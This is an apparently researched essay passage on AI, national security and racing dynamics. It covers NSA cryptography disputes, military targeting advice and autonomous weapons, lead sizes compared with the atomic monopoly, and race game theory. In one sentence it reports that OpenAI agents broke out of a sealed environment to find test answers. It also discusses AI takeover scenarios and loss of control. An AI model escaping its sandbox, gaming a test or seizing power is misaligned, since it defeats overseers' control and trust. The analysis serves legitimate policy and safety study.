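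### The request to pause

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any later work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports such a request, but could not establish whether every company had complied. He adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. The NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

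*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to repair their systems, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People come to trust a code when it survives attacks, so researchers who stop attacking codes also stop finding out which ones to replace. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and would benefit from more spending on cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

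The disagreement depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. A pause protects against theft, because nobody can steal a weakness that nobody has found, but it doesn't prevent independent discovery. If American companies stop for six months and a foreign laboratory finds the weakness in the third month, it can read American messages before the Americans know that their code is unsafe. The October dates support Goldwasser's view about American companies, but they are weaker evidence about China, whose laboratories have less computing power.

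OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up the same change. The agency also told them in its guidance to remove several older encryption methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

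The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from a weakness that other countries have not fixed. There is no public evidence that it has used these discoveries for spying, and its advice to abandon the vulnerable codes will make the discoveries less useful to all spies, including its own.

### The work behind an answer

Anthropic presented its refutation in a paper, the kind of output an oracle gives. The model found the core algorithm with no human input, producing 14 million tokens, or word fragments, in the process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 700 hours to read them all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. The model's attack on HAWK took about 60 hours, and Birch describes the model as working largely on its own.

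Another of Anthropic's mathematical results shows more clearly what a system may do during such a run. Jarred Sumner, the programmer behind the Bun rewrite, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and according to Anthropic, Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound, a smaller result in the same area.

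An agent produced the answer that the user received. Such a system could still count as an oracle by interface if the computer was sealed off, because its commands changed nothing outside. That depends on the seal holding, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in the Hugging Face incident while looking for answers to a test. Byrnes's proposed rule that an AI may only display pixels on a screen would also need to cover the machines behind the screen. A developer who obeyed a stricter version, which banned commands and copies of the model, might still have found the 3-SAT algorithm by letting one model reason at length. The second run would have been harder to repeat, because it relied on programs to test ideas numerically.

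### Advice and autonomous weapons

Military advice is harder to check than a decryption key. An officer can try a key on a message, but may be unable to fully test a claim that a building holds weapons without entering or destroying the building.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (since renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officers could consult Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports. If a drone filmed a lorry beside a bridge, an advisory system might label the lorry a missile launcher, place it third on a list of targets and suggest an aircraft to attack it. An officer would then approve or reject the strike.

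An autonomous weapon would find the lorry and attack it. The department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this requirement by deciding when and where to launch the weapon, without approving each target.

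Advice alone already saves a lot of time. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven had matched the efficiency of a targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. During the American strikes on Iran in early 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that people would always make the final decision to fire. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

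A smaller staff also has less time to review each suggestion. If 2,000 people working around the clock examined 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend 48 hours of work on each, while 20 people could spend only 29 minutes. Better software may make those 29 minutes more productive, but only if the officers use them to question the software's conclusions.

Autonomous weapons have their largest advantage where operators cannot communicate with them. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones under constant manual control. A person usually still chose the target. Better advice would not help a pilot whose commands never reach the drone, so an army that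 used AI only for advice would be at a disadvantage under jamming.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to allow military advice while excluding autonomous weapons. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. In early 2026, the department demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He supported using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning operations. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but he considered current models too unreliable for them. The department replied that it had no plans for either excluded use and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

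The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. A federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

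OpenAI said that its agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said the models would run only in the cloud, so the military could not install them on a drone. This limit on the interface is useful where jamming is likely to cut a drone's connection to the cloud. Over a working network, somebody could still connect a cloud model to a weapon, so the contract's other terms would have to prevent that.

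The Pentagon found a second supplier in a day but could not replace Claude as quickly. Trump had allowed up to six months to remove it from military systems, and American forces reportedly used it in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after his order. This was a mild form of the dependence on oracles that Armstrong had warned about.

### Following the machine

Whether advice is safer than an autonomous weapon depends largely on how often people reject bad suggestions. Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers briefly saw a series of images labeled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall one image's label and decide whether to fire a missile at it. Before they made their final choice, a robot gave its opinion, which they didn't know was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed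 their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

The volunteers were not trained officers, and they had little to go on besides a fading memory, which would make anyone easier to persuade. Knowledge of AI may help, but a little may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more still. A short training course could therefore make some officers rely too much on AI.

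Even careful reviewers don't always improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI at the task and worsen it when they weren't. This is a serious problem for the idea that an officer's approval makes an expert system's advice safe. But it doesn't justify removing the officer, because the experiments measured accuracy, and an officer also decides whether a correctly identified target is worth the deaths of people nearby.

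Very short reviews may leave no time for that judgement. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a suspected militant by a program called Lavender, which was not a language model. The officers reportedly knew that it was wrong about 10% of the time. At that pace, an officer would approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. The Israeli military denied that a machine identified its targets and said that analysts examined each one independently. If the report is accurate, this advice differed from an autonomous weapon only in that an officer briefly reviewed each name.

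The difference in legal responsibility is larger. An officer who approves a strike is an obvious person to question afterwards. After an autonomous weapon's mistake, investigators may have to divide responsibility between the commander who launched it, the officials who approved the design and the company that trained the software. But naming one person can also hide the part other people played in the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for an operator who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled.

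Armed forces could measure how much control their officers have by inserting known errors into target lists during exercises and counting how many the officers catch while working at wartime speed. An officer who catches nearly all of them is exercising judgement. If most errors get through, the advisory system is close to an autonomous weapon in practice.

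## How large a lead must be: the atomic bomb and AI

An army whose software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 has an advantage until its rivals have similar software. Some writers expect the first developer of very capable AI to gain a far greater advantage, because AI can also do the work of AI researchers. A developer that is slightly ahead could use its AI to build a better one before its rivals do, then use that one to build the next. Its lead would grow each time, and it would eventually turn that lead into economic and military power that nobody could match.

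In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which an AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought the speed of progress after crossover would largely determine whether one project gained a decisive lead. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, a project with a three-month lead would finish before the next one started. If the same change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

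Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in 1991.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, point out that AI could drive such a feedback loop by improving its own software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Improving software needs no new equipment, so one company could make a lot of progress in private. Making better or more chips requires suppliers in several countries, who would all share in the gains and could all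 withhold their help. A single developer is therefore most likely to get far ahead of everyone else by improving software.

### Months and multiples

Suppose capability doubles every d months, and a follower takes the same path as the leader but L months later. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Time for capability to double | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
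|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A six-month lead matters little if capability doubles once a year, but a great deal if it doubles every month. METR found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead is a ratio of 1.8, so when the leader's model can manage a nine-hour task, the follower's can manage a five-hour one.

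A ratio of 64 is harder to interpret. It might mean that the leader's AI can finish a project that would take a person 64 weeks, while the follower's can finish only a one-week project. The leader would not have 64 times as many aircraft. The formula also assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind while progress speeds up, but a follower that can copy the leader may narrow the gap.

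### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, the United States had the most powerful weapon ever built without its main rival having one.

The monopoly brought the United States limited benefits. Japan surrendered within a week of the second atomic attack. After that, the bomb helped reassure Western Europe while the Americans sent most of their army home, but it won few concessions from Stalin. At a conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked his American counterpart whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The Soviet Union later rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

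The Americans had very few bombs. In *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), the historian David Alan Rosenberg put the total in mid-1948 at about 50, none of them assembled. Preparing one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

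Some people still wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman never made this threat. The threat might have failed, and carrying it out would have meant killing millions of people soon after a world war. Bostrom gave similar reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage, but he thought an AI with its own goals might be less hesitant.

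American officials also didn't know how long they had. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. A government may wait too long to use its lead if it overestimates it, or act in a hurry if it underestimates it.

The four-year gap was long by Cold War standards. Bostrom's book tabulates strategically important technology races, and the dates of the first tests, flights or deployments give these gaps for five of them.

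| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
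| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of the gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs depends on the definition, since the Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission and the Soviet Union didn't test a full two-stage bomb until November 1955. In the space races, both countries had large programmes by the time the first one succeeded. AI in 2026 is more like those races than like the atomic bomb, because several companies are building similar systems by similar methods and each knows roughly what the others are attempting.

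The atomic case can also lead people to underestimate how quickly theft could close a lead in AI. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years. But Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief with enough suitable computers could start using almost immediately.

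### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Epoch reported in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026". Five points convert to a little over four months. But by 17 November, eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. OpenAI must have been close to finishing that model when Anthropic set its record. Converting points into months shows how long the trend would have taken to reach a score, but a particular rival may take much more or less time.

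The gap between countries has been larger. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. With a doubling time of seven months, the average lag corresponds to a ratio of two. If the doubling time halved and China stayed seven months behind, the ratio would be four.

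Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were about four months and eight points behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. But at the long-run rate of progress, gaining eight points should take nearly seven months. Such figures disagree partly because capabilities rise in jumps, when companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a follower with the nearest leading model above it, the nearest one below it or a smooth line through all the leading models. Using the model above tends to make the gap look shorter, and using the one below tends to make it look longer.

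Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different comparison and puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. Followers may be further behind in skills with military value. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for computer security matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

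The gap can sound trivial when reported as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. On Epoch's index, which is a different measure, a model that scored 164 when the leader scored 174 would be less than 6% behind but would still need almost nine months to catch up at the usual pace.

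All of these comparisons use released models. A company may have a much better model that only its staff can use, so the real leads could be longer. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in codes.

### Chips, theft and copying

Computing power is the hardest part of the American lead to copy. "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), from Epoch AI, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. If AI does most of the research, the number of chips a developer has also limits how many AI researchers it can run. A follower that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

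Some chips reach China despite the American export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth through Malaysia. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Bloomberg reported in November that at least two Chinese data centres had advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had not approved for export to China. Nvidia had by then stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Smuggling on this scale helps China, but it is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend on data centres each year.

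Software leaks more easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025, and the two philosophers doubted that any could reach level four or five within a few months. A follower can also train its own model on large numbers of answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. This requires only ordinary customer access, so it works on an oracle as well as on an agent. The leader could refuse to sell access, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

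Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between the leading companies. A researcher who remembers which of a hundred expensive experiments worked might save a new employer months, even without being able to take the model itself.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks,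 and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it said the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". This weakens the finding as public evidence, but it also shows a leading company keeping its methods from its rivals, as we would expect if the argument for a widening lead is right.

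To double overall progress, researchers would have to get far more than twice as much work done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If total growth doubles while the growth in computing power stays the same, the contribution from better methods must triple.

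Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. In a simple economic model with both inputs equally important,

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that they are working about 12 times as fast.

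Their own estimates may be too high. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A METR study had found a speedup of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, reported an average speedup of four times. AI research can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI reports that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. AI did little of the research then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

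Forecasts have varied widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The same month, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecast slower progress. It also criticised the AI Futures Project's model because changing one of its 33 parameters could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

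METR's findings at Anthropic reversed the trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. Much of the new forecast is based on one partly redacted study of one company, although several of their simpler calculations give similar dates.

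Even if they are right about the pace, the leader won't necessarily pull away, because OpenAI and Google can use their own models for research in the same way. If all the leading companies double their speed together, the gaps between them stay the same number of months. OpenAI's quick response to Anthropic's record in November suggests that no company had pulled away yet, at least among released models.

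### The case against a decisive lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI capability would let its owner dominate everyone else. If levels were numbered, a country with level 30 AI might defeat one with level 15 AI but not one with level 29 AI. If so, reaching a particular level first would give no decisive advantage unless the leader was far ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could get that far ahead. Each improvement may need much more data and computing power than the last, while a follower can use methods the leader has already tested. Theft and distillation also narrow the gap, and a rival that feared domination might sabotage the leader's data centres. They admit that these arguments are not conclusive, because a large lead could appear quickly if better software keeps producing better software without diminishing returns.

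One counterargument is that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the AI that provides it, and a developer who lets AI redesign itself at great speed is more likely to lose control. The race could then leave an AI dominant instead of a country. This is a reason not to want such a lead, but it doesn't show that nobody could get one. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control, rightly or wrongly, would still see a reason to race.

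Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead is possible even if progress is gradual and shared among many projects. He argued that someone with a thirty-year technological lead during the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes history move ten to a hundred times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

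He also answered the objection that a dominant project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which resembles Christiano's reason for doubting that one firm could dominate. Every project can use public discoveries, but a project that keeps its own discoveries secret can use those as well, so it can be ahead of everyone while producing only a small share of the world's new ideas. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain the ability to dominate in this way at 30% or more.

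He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and a rival can make ten a year, so the rival is three years behind. If general progress makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival can make 100 a year, and the same 30 secrets give a lead of less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 300 secrets.

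The weak point in the formula 2^(L/d) is that the lead, L, can shrink when the doubling time, d, falls. If shared discoveries cut the doubling time from 12 months to three, a six-month lead shrinks to six weeks, and the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. The ratio rises to four only if the lead stays at six months. Kokotajlo compares a lead that stays the same to two identical cars that speed up on the same slip road. The car that entered three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead on the motorway, though the distance between them has grown. Shared discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars and narrows the gap in seconds.

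The correction greatly weakens the argument. To support it, there would have to be evidence that the leader produces most of its own progress and keeps it secret, a condition close to Bostrom's crossover. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rapid period would probably have enough. If AI is responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic and Anthropic doesn't publish how, its lead would shrink less than leads did when companies published their methods. So far, rivals seem able to make much the same progress on their own.

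### Economic advantage

A lead in AI can make a company or a country rich without making it dominant. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output used AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would take about 14 years to reach 90% of world output. If the others copied its AI after one year and also grew by 30%, its share would level off at about 30%.

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), another Forethought paper. If AI and robots can build more AI and robots, economic growth may keep speeding up. A country that stays one year behind would then fall further behind in output every year. Davidson concludes that the leader could end up with nearly all of the world's production without attacking anybody. His argument depends on the lag lasting while factories, mines and power stations multiply,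 and rivals can see and imitate these much more easily than a training method.

Past technologies also spread slowly inside the countries that invented them. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. Their share reached about half by 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings before the motors saved much money. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained economic leadership in the industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies widely than by inventing them first.

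AI may not need forty years, because people can use it through the computers they already have, and an agent that can use ordinary office software requires no new building. Improvements to the physical economy take longer. If an AI designs a better crane, the port's director still has to order it, wait for the steel and close a berth to install it. By the time the crane works, a competitor whose AI is six months behind may have a similar one.

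### Military advantage

The delay between a design and its use matters even more in war. An army has to make a new weapon in large numbers, test it and train people to use it. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity as an example of a technology with many uses and found that its military effects took decades to develop and depended on a broad industrial base. They expect AI to follow a similar pattern. If a new drone takes two years to reach the front and a rival is seven months behind in AI, the rival can begin its own version long before the first drone arrives.

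Software is the main exception, because a state can use a new way into an enemy's computers, or a weakness in its codes, within hours of finding it. The six-to-seven-month lead that Barry measured in computer security may therefore be worth more than the same lead in robotics. But an attack that exposes the method lets the victim fix the weakness, so the advantage can disappear as soon as the state uses it widely.

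A decisive lead must be larger when rivals have nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs, but the main rivals of today's leading AI powers can destroy cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this deterrent, for example with sensors that find hidden submarines and drones that disable missiles before launch. The political scientist James Fearon, however, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, as reported in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

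The attacker would need a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a rival launches 200 warheads and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. It would stop all of them with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per warhead, that rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city. A flaw shared across the defence could make the result far worse, and nobody could test the whole system realistically beforehand. A leader might accept those odds in desperation, but its position could hardly be called domination.

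That doesn't make a partial advantage safe. Rendall and his co-authors warn that a government that merely fears losing its deterrent may become quicker to launch in a crisis. An AI could also help its owner gain power without a war. Kokotajlo later worried that a company could take over its own government through AI-assisted lobbying and manipulation, possibly with the AI itself controlling the company. The country's nuclear weapons wouldn't protect against that, because whoever took over would control them.

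### An oracle's contribution to its successor

An oracle could also help its owner build better AI. The owner could ask it for a training method that needs half the computing power, and would get the full saving whether a person or a machine typed in the code. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that a model can produce a major new method as a written answer. An oracle would help less with the rest of the work, as a hypothetical research project can illustrate.

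| Stage | People alone | With an oracle | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | 2 days | Minutes | Minutes |
| Writing and setting up the code | 4 days | 1 day | Minutes |
| Running the experiment | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total | 10 days | About 5 days | About 4 days |

When experiments take four days, the agent's owner gains little over the oracle's owner. If more chips cut the experiment to a tenth of that time, a round takes 1.4 days with the oracle and 0.4 with the agent, so the agent's owner works 3.5 times as fast. If the two owners started level, and the agent's owner could then double its capability every two months and the oracle's owner every seven, the agent's owner would be 32 times as capable as the oracle's owner after 14 months.

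An oracle's owner could therefore benefit from a feedback loop and still lose to a rival whose agents run the experiments. The owner's best protection would be a chip shortage that made everyone wait for results. The owner would also have some time to read the oracle's proposals before training a successor on them, time that the faster developer would have to give up.

Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two kinds of loop apart. A company could sell only an oracle and let agents do its research. Its customers would see a text box that answers questions, but not the agents working on the company's computers, which would determine its lead.

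## Models of the race and what they predict

Suppose two companies are equally close to very capable AI, and each must decide whether to work carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works fast, it wins. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a fast winner has a 20% chance of causing one. Without a disaster, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. A disaster is worth −10 to both companies. The table gives a company's average result.

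| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | −2 |
| Company is fast | 6 | 2 |

The company does better by working fast whether its rival is careful (6 rather than 5) or fast (2 rather than −2). The same is true for the rival, so both work fast and expect 2 each, although both would expect 5 if they were careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes how people apply it to AI, with developers who would like to stop but expect somebody worse to build the technology if they do.

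If a worse disaster lowers each company's payoff by 20 instead of 10, a fast company expects only 4 against a careful rival, which is less than the 5 it would get by being careful too. Against a fast rival, it still does better by working fast. Each company now wants to be careful if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between countries is a trust dilemma. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, a race would greatly increase the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so states should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise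 suggests that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, but in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word.

### The 2013 model

Real developers differ in skill, and they can give up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

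A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions, because a team can gain at most 1 by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

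Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The team also adds ε to the chance of a disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a result above 1 means complete safety. If e and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 4/5.

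Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A strong team can afford more precautions because it will probably win anyway, and the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

When e and μ are both 1, the winning team chooses a safety level of x/n, where x is its capability and n is the number of teams. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 5/6, so its safety level averages 1/6 and the chance of disaster is 5/6.

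If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Call it Δ. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

which is therefore the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake, again up to a limit of 1. With e and μ at 1, the average gap is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, so the chances of disaster are again 2/3 and 5/6.

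The next table adds the results for half as much enmity, with μ still at 1.

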